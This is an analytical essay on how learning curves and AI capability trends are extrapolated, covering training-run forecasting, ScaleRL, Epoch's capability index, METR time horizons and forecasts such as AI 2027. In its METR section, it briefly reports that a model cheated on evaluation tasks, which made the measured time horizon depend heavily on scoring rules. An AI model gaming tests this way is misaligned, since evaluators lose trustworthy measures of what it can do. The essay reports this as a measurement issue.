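A single AI agent can also work on a research problem without a population of programs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts in *RE-Bench* (2024). The benchmark has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a GPU kernel faster, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but gained less from extra time.

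OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested how well AI agents and people with machine-learning doctorates could reproduce the results of research papers. The o1 model led at first, but the people overtook it after about 24 hours. On three papers, the people's best attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Both comparisons used models from 2024, and their tasks were different, so the rise in the crossover time from between two and eight hours to about 24 isn't evidence that agents had become better at long projects. The comparisons also don't show where the crossover lies for the agents of 2026, or whether it still exists on tasks of this length. *EdgeBench* followed newer agents for 12 hours per task, but an agent's learning curve alone can't show when an expert would overtake it. To find out, researchers would have to give current agents and experts the same tasks for several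 days, which is expensive mainly because of the experts' time.

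## Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

Developers often train hundreds of versions of a network with different settings and keep the best one. If they could tell early which runs were about to stall, they could stop those runs and save most of the computation. They would also like to know how well a promising run will eventually perform, but predicting that is much harder than picking out the weak runs.

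### Why early results rarely reveal a ceiling

Suppose the scores of two learners follow the hyperbolas 100t/(t + 1,000) and 200t/(t + 2,100).

| Time t | 100t/(t + 1,000) | 200t/(t + 2,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 4.76 | 4.65 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| 200 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 10,000 | 90.9 | 165.3 |

Up to t = 100, the scores stay within 5% of each other and never differ by more than about 0.11 points, even though one learner can never pass 100 and the other is heading for 200. If the measurements were noisy by half a point, someone with a few dozen of them from this stretch would have little chance of telling the learners apart.

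A hyperbola at/(t + b) starts as nearly a straight line with slope a/b, which is 0.100 for one learner and 0.095 for the other. Early data therefore give a good estimate of a/b but a poor one of a, the ceiling. We can estimate a and b separately only once the curve bends, and at t = 100 the first curve is only 9% below its initial straight line and the second less than 5%.

Predicting the near future is easier. Someone who picked the wrong curve at t = 100 would be only about 4% off at t = 200. At t = 10,000, the same mistake would make the forecast 45% too low or 82% too high.

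### Stopping weak runs

The simplest way to save computation is to compare runs with one another and stop the weak ones early, which requires no formula. Successive halving trains many versions briefly, drops the weakest, gives the others more time, and repeats. Google's tuning service Vizier similarly stops a run if it falls behind the median of earlier runs at the same point. Both methods go wrong when they stop a slow starter that would have overtaken the rest.

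Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter proposed a method in 2015 that extrapolates each run separately. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, Nguyen and Singh, 2026) describes how the method fits several families of curve to the first part of a run, combines them with different weights, and extends the result. The program stops a run that is unlikely to beat the best one so far. For example, if the best finished run reached 92% accuracy and the combined forecast gives the current run a 2% chance of passing that, continuing is probably a waste. Using several families is a sensible precaution because the predicted ceiling can depend heavily on the formula. But if every formula can only rise and level off, the method can't predict a late jump.

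Later methods replaced the formulas with neural networks. LC-PFN, which Adriaensen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a network trained in advance on artificial learning curves. Given the start of a real curve, it estimates how likely different continuations are. The accuracy of its forecasts depends on how closely the artificial curves resemble real ones.

Learned predictors find it surprisingly hard to beat the assumption that a run's error will stay where it is. The table gives fuller results from Hofmann and Mäder's forecasting experiment, as average errors in predicting the logarithm of a run's final error. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

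| Forecast | After 12 epochs | After 24 | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Model of the latest measurements, trained on 1,000 runs | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Model of the run's history, trained on 1,000 runs | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |
| Model of the run's history, trained on 200 runs | 0.483 | 0.398 | 0.368 |

After 48 epochs, a fifth of the maximum length, the history model had lost its early advantage, and when trained on only 200 runs it did worse than a forecast of no change. Much of this is probably because runs improve quickly at first and then slowly, so a forecast of no change is nearly right once a run has made most of its progress. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the advantage could disappear at a different point with other networks or tasks.

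### What gradients and weights add

Naik and colleagues tested whether measurements from inside a network improve the forecast. They trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, using three network designs and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. At every epoch they recorded the loss, the training accuracy, how consistently the gradient pointed in one direction, and how much the weights had grown. A separate model used the measurements from the first five epochs and four settings, such as the learning rate, to predict the final accuracy.

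For ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Guessing the average accuracy every time gave an error of 26.9 points, but that baseline is easy to beat because many of the runs failed badly.

The comparisons between different kinds of information are more useful. With only the loss and accuracy curves, the forecast error was about 7.5 points. Adding the gradient and weight measurements lowered it to about 4.9, and adding the four settings instead lowered it to about 4.0. So a good part of the forecasting success came from knowing which settings tend to fail, and a developer could partly know that before the run starts. This may also be why forecasts after one epoch were almost as good as those after five. The gradient and weight measurements helped in all six combinations of network and dataset, but in some the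 benefit was too small to matter.

The accuracy predictions did not transfer well to a different dataset. A model trained on CIFAR-10 runs of ResNet-18 was off by 31.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, about eight times the error of one trained on Fashion-MNIST, mainly because accuracies there were typically about 22 points higher. The transferred model was still good at predicting which runs would end in the better half. Naik and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to help people allocate computation, but warn against stopping runs automatically.

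### Curves that do not keep improving

The usual formulas assume that more of the resource always helps, and that each extra amount helps less than the one before. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested these assumptions on curves of error against training set size. A curve is monotone if the error never rises and convex if the returns keep diminishing. They trained 28 kinds of learner on up to 265 datasets, mostly tabular, and measured each learner's error at closely spaced training set sizes, with 25 repeats.

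On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone and 10.3% significantly non-convex, and 14.3% broke at least one of the two assumptions. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many sizes per curve, gave 8.1%, so its measurements were too far apart to detect some of the violations. The true share could be higher than 14.3%, because the test counted a violation only if it was very unlikely to be noise.

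A few learners produced most of the violations. The violation rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests (which combine many such trees) and 5.3% for logistic regression, compared with 27.9% for a simple neural network, 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Putting all the input features on a common scale removed most of the neural network's violations but did little for most of the other learners.

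Extrapolating from early results can go badly wrong with linear discriminant analysis. Its error often falls, rises to a peak when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of features, and then falls again. With 100 features, someone who stopped at 100 examples might conclude that more data increases the error, when it would soon start to reduce it. Other learning curves dip, meaning the error gets worse and does not recover within the available data. Some of the simple neural networks improved abruptly after a long flat stretch.

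When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law, its typical squared error was more than ten times as large on non-monotone curves as on monotone ones. This was the error on the points used for fitting, so it does not directly measure forecast error. But a formula that fits those points poorly is unlikely to predict later ones well. They also ran successive halving on two groups of five learners. It almost always chose the best or second-best learner in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently. Extrapolating from a fitted formula may not solve this problem, since Yan and colleagues note that it often fails to beat choosing whichever learner is ahead at the last measurement.

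### Fifty X-rays, or a million

Extrapolating from small training sets is appealing in medicine, where experts have to label every example. In *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) fitted power laws to the performance of four chest X-ray classifiers on 21 conditions, using at most 50 positive cases per condition. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. They concluded that the early slope of the learning curve reliably predicts the final plateau.

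That conclusion is too strong, because the fitting procedure allowed only asymptotes between 0.8 and 1. ResNet-50, the general-purpose baseline network, scored below 0.8 on 17 of the 21 conditions even with all the available data. Some of those curves might have risen above 0.8 with more cases, but the fit required all of them to.

Nechaev and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how many positive cases each classifier would need to reach 0.9. The answers ranged from 8 to infinity. For ResNet-50, they were over a million or infinite on 16 conditions. Estimates like these are extremely sensitive to the asymptote. Suppose the curve is

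ROC-AUC = α − 0.5/√n

where n is the number of positive cases. If α is 0.91, reaching 0.9 takes 2,500 cases. If α is 0.901, it takes 250,000, and if α is 0.9, no number is enough. All three curves are within 0.01 of each other at every n. It is therefore much safer to forecast the score from a given amount of data than the amount of data needed for a given score.

### A forecast from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours

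The largest test of extrapolation within a run is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to examine reinforcement learning of language models on mathematics problems. Its final combination of methods is called ScaleRL.

Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that it did not train on. The pass rate R is the share of correct attempts. Khatri and colleagues described its rise with

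R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This is the *EdgeBench* sigmoid with computation C in place of time and a starting pass rate of R₀ instead of zero. The fit gives the asymptote A, the steepness B, and C_mid, the computation needed for half the eventual gain.

In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave an asymptote of 0.645. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the measured pass rates closely followed the curve.

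This is a success, but the second half of the run was not very hard to predict. According to the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The remaining improvement was at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further change would also have been nearly right. The fit used data out to more than four times C_mid, well past the bend in the curve, whereas the data in the example with two hyperbolas covered at most a tenth of the time to the halfway point.

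The choice of formula mattered more than one might expect this late in a run. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the asymptote at 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 instead lowered it to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B

which is itself a power law with an offset. The two formulas therefore agree about the late part of the curve and disagree about the earlier part. The power law found the right asymptote only when Khatri and colleagues fitted it to late data alone, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. By then there is much less reason to want a forecast.

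To estimate the error, they ran a smaller ScaleRL run three times. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they adopted a margin of 0.02 and treated smaller differences between methods as noise. Three runs are few, and the margin covers only the variation between repeats, not the possibility that the sigmoid is the wrong formula.

Most of the fits left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises almost linearly during that time and only later follows the sigmoid. Less stable methods often flatten too soon at this stage or depart from the curve in other ways. For the long run, putting the early data back did not change the asymptote. In shorter runs, the early points make up more of the data and could skew the fit. The fast early gains are therefore a poor basis for judging where a run will end.

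### An asymptote belongs to a recipe

Khatri and colleagues also varied the training method, batch size, maximum answer length and model. The last column of the table, calculated from the fitted values, shows how much of its eventual gain each version had made by 4,000 GPU-hours.

| Version of ScaleRL | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Asymptote A | Gain made by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 70% |
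| Smaller batches | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 | 65% |
| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 15% |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 12% |
| Larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 48% |

Larger batches and longer answers trail the standard version at 4,000 GPU-hours, but both eventually overtake it. The difference in asymptotes, 0.035, is larger than the error margin. A developer who compared short runs and kept the leader would have discarded the better methods. PPO agents that took smaller steps likewise learned more slowly at first, but the smaller steps later prevented a stall.

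The asymptote can even depend on how a program rounds numbers. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. Small differences in their arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities, which distorts the updates. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, the fitted asymptote of an early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model, problems and scoring. The lower asymptote was therefore a result of rounding error, not the limit of the task or of reinforcement learning.

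Both figures are extrapolated from runs of only a few thousand GPU-hours, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The benefit also depended on the rest of the recipe. Removing the 32-bit fix from the complete ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix still helped the larger one. Undoing any single design choice in the complete recipe left the asymptote within the 0.02 margin and mostly affected how quickly the model approached it.

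Policy entropy did not reliably predict the asymptote. Entropy followed almost the same path per training step with standard and larger batches, yet the larger batches gave much better results on a separate mathematics test. A formula like the one from Cui's group, which derives a performance ceiling from entropy, would need different constants for the two batch sizes.

### A power law with no ceiling

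Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reached a seemingly different result for the same kind of training. They trained models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. Their test loss L was the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. It followed

log L = −k log C + E

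where k and E are constants for a given model. They fitted this line to the early steps of a run, extended it over the remaining steps, and reported that it matched the results closely, with R² above 0.99. The formula worked for two families of models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

R² compares a forecast with guessing the average, which is a very weak baseline for a curve that falls steadily. A more serious limitation is that the formula has no floor, so when extended far enough, it predicts that the model will solve practically every problem. Khatri's group found a curve in longer runs that flattens towards a pass rate of about 0.65.

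The two results are compatible if Tan and colleagues' runs mostly covered the steep part of the curve. They describe the straight line as holding "during the rapid performance ascent". In that case, a developer could use the line to predict the next stretch of a run, but not where the improvement will end.

### When extrapolation has worked

The successful forecasts kept the recipe fixed. A change to the learning rate, the data or the software can start a different curve, as the rounding fix did. A run can also become unstable without any deliberate change. One GRPO recipe that Khatri and colleagues tested broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers were cut off by the length limit. A sigmoid never falls, so it cannot predict such a breakdown. The share of cut-off answers was a better warning sign than the learning curve, and training usually became unstable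 once that share reached 10% to 15%.

Extrapolation also needs a smooth measure of performance. Each point on the ScaleRL curve averages 16,000 attempts. At a pass rate of 60%, chance typically moves that average by 0.4 percentage points or less. Fitness in the Avida continuations, by contrast, rose in sudden jumps, and half of the fitted ceilings were too low.

The forecasts apply to problems like those used in training. With small batches, ScaleRL's pass rate kept rising on held-out problems from the training collection while its results on other tests stalled. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on several mathematics tests but hardly any on programming and science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles as they improved at mathematics, so even a perfect forecast of the mathematics curve would have given the wrong direction for the puzzles.

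Predictions also have to stay within a modest multiple of the observed range. Khatri and colleagues usually predicted twice as far as their data went, and almost three times as far for the larger model. The power law for Lenski's bacteria predicted two and a half times as far. A good fit to the data does not justify predicting much further, because Novikov showed that quite different mechanisms can produce the same curve, and those mechanisms may end differently.

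Predictors trained on other runs can predict further ahead, as Hofmann and Mäder's history model did after 12 epochs. But that model had learned from 1,000 finished runs. A developer tuning a small network can often collect that many, whereas for the largest training runs, few finished runs of the same size exist.

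## From one run to successive AI systems

Forecasts based on the early part of a run fail when someone changes the training recipe, and AI developers change it with nearly every new model. A stall in one run is therefore weak evidence that AI progress as a whole will stall. But critics have argued since the 1960s that the field itself makes fast early gains and then gets stuck.

### The first-step fallacy

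The best-known of these critics was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes him describing a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in AI. He already saw signs of stagnation in language translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving.

Dreyfus blamed the optimism of AI researchers on the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. This is the belief that early programs lie on a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) adds newer examples, in which people called the chess computer Deep Blue,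 IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 first steps or steps towards something much more general.

The fallacy is a mistake about where progress leads. A monkey that has climbed one tree may well climb a taller one, and the analogy gives no reason to expect it to stop soon. Predicting a stall also requires the recurrent pattern, which rests on a small sample of four research areas in the field's first decade or so.

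Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, which mocked the argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. A review of Dreyfus's book in *The New York Review of Books* agreed that small early successes had made researchers overconfident, but questioned how much this mattered. Researchers can be overconfident about a method that still has much room to improve.

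Later progress is better evidence against Dreyfus's view. Computers now translate well, recognise images and beat people at chess, all areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation. However, much of this progress came from a change of method. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two early schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics and an idealised picture of the brain. Modern neural networks come from the statistical school. Dreyfus could therefore have been right about the limits of the logical approach, but it was wrong to infer that translation would not improve.

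*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) defends a version of his point. It argues that solving a benchmark doesn't solve the general problem, and that there may be no scale for measuring the distance to general intelligence. It also says the remaining step may be small once the necessary insights have occurred. If so, a slowdown in benchmark scores would be poor evidence that the goal is far away.

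### Three S-curves and their upper envelope

The best score across successive AI systems can keep rising even if every method they use levels off. Suppose the scores of three methods follow the logistic curve s(t) = A/(1 + e^(−2(t − m))), where t is in years. Their ceilings A are 20, 40 and 60 points, and they reach half their ceilings at m = 1, 3 and 5 years.

| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Best available |
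|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 1.1 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 7.2 | 35.2 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 39.3 | 30.0 | 39.3 |
| 6 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |

The last column gives the highest score among the three methods in each year. Someone who fitted a curve to method 1 in year 3 would have correctly predicted that it had little improvement left, but would not have predicted the threefold rise in the best score over the next four years. Each method has its own ceiling, just as the asymptote in ScaleRL changed with the recipe.

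The envelope does have pauses. It gains only 2.4 points between years 2 and 3, then 15.2 the following year. Measurements taken only in years 2, 4 and 6 would fall on a straight line.

The first two curves also don't guarantee the third. In year 3, method 3 scores 1.1 points and looks useless. If nobody had developed it further, the series would have ended at 40.

Something similar has happened with language models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and the best non-reasoning models by 6. GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring non-reasoning model in Epoch's series, reached 137.6 in February 2025, but the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months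 earlier. The older approach was still improving when reasoning models, which were improving faster, overtook it.

### What the capability index shows

Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates the other scores relative to them. These are some of the record-holders from a table Epoch published in September 2026.

| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
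| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 166. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch re-estimates them, and other editions give 125.8 for GPT-4 and 167 for Astra.

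The record score rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year after GPT-4, then by about 40 points over the next two and a half years, so the slow year was not the flat end of a learning curve. The intervals around consecutive record-holders' scores often overlap, so a new record doesn't always mean a better model, but they are far too narrow to explain the whole rise.

The index also hides differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

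### Benchmarks that run out before the systems do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.50% when it came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working context.

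OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A later model can gain at most 2 points, so the curve will flatten even if models keep improving. Researchers need harder problems to find out whether the systems have stopped improving.

METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but its task set does. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a curve to the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

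1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h. METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*).

If a model completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended on how METR treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If horizons double every four months, that factor of 24 equals about a year and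 a half of progress.

Smaller choices in method also change the estimates. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, which used a new version of the task set. METR (2026) later removed an unintended penalty from its curve-fitting, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

Even a well-measured doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from moving through this easier range.

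In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks.

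### Growing inputs and human research

A rising series is also not guaranteed to continue. In the example with three curves, suppose that each method needs ten times as much computation as the one before. The best score then rises by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and a developer with enough computation for only the first increase gets stuck at 40.

The series also depends on people finding the next method. In *RE-Bench*, the AI agents of 2024 gained less from extra time than human experts did, but AI systems now seem to do more of the research. In a November 2026 report on Anthropic, summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI's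 own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

That evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Mowshowitz also concedes that the public models alone could support the view that the rate has not changed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending stops accelerating, but it need not slow if AI research is the main cause.

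Naam's larger objection is that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths inferred from the capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap depends on whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are based on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold adjustment would reduce the gaps to factors of about 4 and 3, or roughly eight and seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, which therefore casts more doubt on the trend than the gap does. But four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as the models improve.

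### How recent forecasts have turned out

Forecasters looking at these data disagree widely. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Naam expects much slower growth. Some earlier forecasts have already been tested.

| Forecast | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes by 2028, 30 by the end of the decade | Probably 15–40 minutes in September 2026 |
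| *AI 2027*, 80% time horizon | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 4 hours in early 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, score on the coding test SWE-bench | 85% by the end of August 2025 | 75% that month |
| Ryan Greenblatt, speed-up in 2026 | 1.15–1.3 times | About 2 times, according to METR |

The first forecast extended a trend in data from 2019 to April 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon is uncertain because Astra was close to the top of the task set, but even the low end of the range, 8 minutes, exceeds the prediction for 2028.

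*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumed that progress would speed up. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter in tdo's thread read the 4-hour figure off the scenario's fastest curve and called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against it. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast. METR had changed its tasks in between, which may have closed part of the gap. But Naam finds that the original scenario's forecast for real tasks was more than 100 times too high.

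Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, though METR's interval reaches down to the top of his range, and METR's estimate includes gains that did not come from AI research. None of these forecasts assumed that progress would slow, so they don't directly test that prediction. The two that were too low assumed that an existing trend would continue or that AI would speed up research only a little.
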